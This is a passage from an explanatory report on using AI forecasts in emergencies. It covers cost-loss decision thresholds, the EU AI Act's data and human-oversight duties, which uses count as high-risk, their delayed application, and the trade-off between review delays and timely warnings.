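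The same model could be badly wrong far from the 5% threshold without affecting any decision. If it gave 30% when the true probability was 80%, the agency would act either way. A test of overall calibration can therefore miss the errors near 5%, which matter most to this agency. L includes only the loss that acting can prevent, so if a warning comes too late for sandbags to prevent more than half of the damage, L drops to 10 and the threshold doubles to 10%.

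SAPEA recommends that authorities set such thresholds before a crisis and independently of the tool that supplies the forecast. AI would work within the rules but not define them. The review cites the trial that followed the earthquake in L'Aquila, Italy, as an example of the legal risk of confusing an uncertain forecast with a decision. It also calls for the rules to reflect fairness and the duty to protect people, since a calculation of average losses does not determine whose losses count.

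The default should also cover cases where the system abstains or the connection fails. If floods followed 8% of past abstentions, an agency that acts at a 5% chance of flooding should treat the next abstention as a reason to act. This works only in familiar conditions, because past frequencies are a poor guide to a new kind of event.

Low thresholds produce many unnecessary actions. At a probability of exactly 5%, 19 out of 20 prove unnecessary. That may be acceptable for sandbags, but repeated evacuations could make residents less willing to leave next time, and the agency should include that effect in C. The formula also assumes that acting on a false alarm does no harm beyond C. For a missile strike, the harm from wrong information can be far greater than the loss from waiting, so the safer default is not to strike until someone has confirmed the target.

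### What the EU's AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act requires some of these measures for AI systems it classifies as high-risk. According to the European Commission's *Article 10*, which shows the law as amended in July 2026, the data used to train and test such a system must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, "to the best extent possible", free of errors and complete for the intended purpose. Developers must examine where the data come from, what they are meant to represent and which biases could affect people's health and safety. They must also identify gaps in the data that prevent compliance and work out how to address them.

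These duties cover most of the errors that start in the records, including source bias and data from the wrong region. They are hardest to fulfil for truncation, because a developer may not know that whole cases are missing and needs outside evidence to correct for them. Article 10 covers the data used to develop and test a system, so it does not deal with an entry that goes out of date in a database the system consults later.

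The European Commission's *Article 14* requires that the people overseeing an AI system be able, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to understand its limits, detect anomalies, interpret and override its output, stop the system, and remain aware of automation bias. It requires separate checks by two people only for certain systems that identify people from biometric data, with exceptions for uses such as policing and border control. It sets no minimum time per check and no share of errors that reviewers must catch.

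*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) therefore considers it hard to tell whether oversight is effective. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) argue that the Act's duty to make people aware of automation bias focuses on the companies that provide AI and does too little about other causes of the bias, such as a system's design and the setting in which people use it. The trial in Pakistan supports their concern, since doctors with 20 hours of AI training still did worse when the advice contained errors.

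Whether these duties apply depends on the use. The table draws on examples from the European Commission's *Essential Services* and *Critical Infrastructure*.

| Use of AI | High-risk? |
|---|---|
| Ranking emergency calls by urgency | yes |
| Sending crews to a wildfire, or recommending where to send them | yes |
| Prioritising patients in an emergency department, without diagnosis | yes |
| Linking water levels to the control of locks in a flood | yes |
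| Transcribing emergency calls | no |
| Identifying flood-prone regions or modelling how a wildfire could spread | no |
| Warning a control centre about a likely power cut | no |

The Commission's guidelines on this classification are still a draft, according to the law firm Paul, Weiss. They seem narrower than SAPEA expected in December 2025, when it cited an AI service for flood warnings and damage assessment as an example of a system with high-risk duties.

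Under the draft examples, the developer of a dispatch system would have to meet these duties, but the developer of the flood forecast it uses might not. The Commission's reasoning about power cuts is also incomplete. It argues that a wrong warning does not itself cause a power cut. This is true of false alarms, but if the system misses a fault, operators who rely on it may not look for one.

None of these duties applies yet, because an amendment called the Digital Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026 according to the law firm Cooley, postponed them. According to Leaseurope, which represents leasing companies, they will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems and from 2 August 2028 to systems built into products. The stand-alone systems include those for emergency calls and dispatch, which would otherwise have had to comply from 2 August 2026. The products include medical devices,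 according to National Law Review.

The Act exempts AI for military and national security purposes, so targeting software like that used in the Minab strike would be exempt even if an EU country's armed forces used it. SAPEA warns that the exemption could also cover a terrorist attack or a chemical incident if a government handles it as a matter of national security.

### Do added checks cost lives?

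The main objection to these measures is that warnings are most useful early, so the delay from a check can cause the harm the check is meant to prevent. For the quarter of correct sepsis alerts that came 45 minutes or less before onset, a five-minute check would use up at least a ninth of the time left.

The cost-loss figures can show how much delay is acceptable. Take the system with 90 correct alarms and 495 false ones, and suppose that reviewers recognise every false alarm. Checking then avoids 495 unnecessary actions, which saves 495 × C. If the delay destroys a share d of the protection that the 90 correct alarms would have brought, it costs d × 90 × L. Checking is worthwhile as long as

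d < (495 × C) / (90 × L)

With C = 1 and L = 20, the limit is 27.5%. If the avoidable loss, L, is 100, the limit falls to 5.5%. The objection is therefore strongest when an easy action protects people from severe danger, such as when a text message tells them to move upstairs. Real reviewers also reject some correct alarms, which lowers the limit further.

The objection applies mainly to referring cases to people and blocking outputs until someone approves them, because these measures cause most of the delay. Re-verifying records, writing down a model's limits and agreeing on thresholds take staff time, but they happen before the emergency and so do not hold up a warning. Conformal ranges take a computer very little time to calculate.

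An agency can also respond in stages. It can send a warning immediately, then check the evidence before it orders an evacuation. The forces near the Chinese ship had time for a similar check before boarding. Staging helps only if the first step is reversible and does little harm when the alarm is false, and if the agency corrects mistakes quickly.
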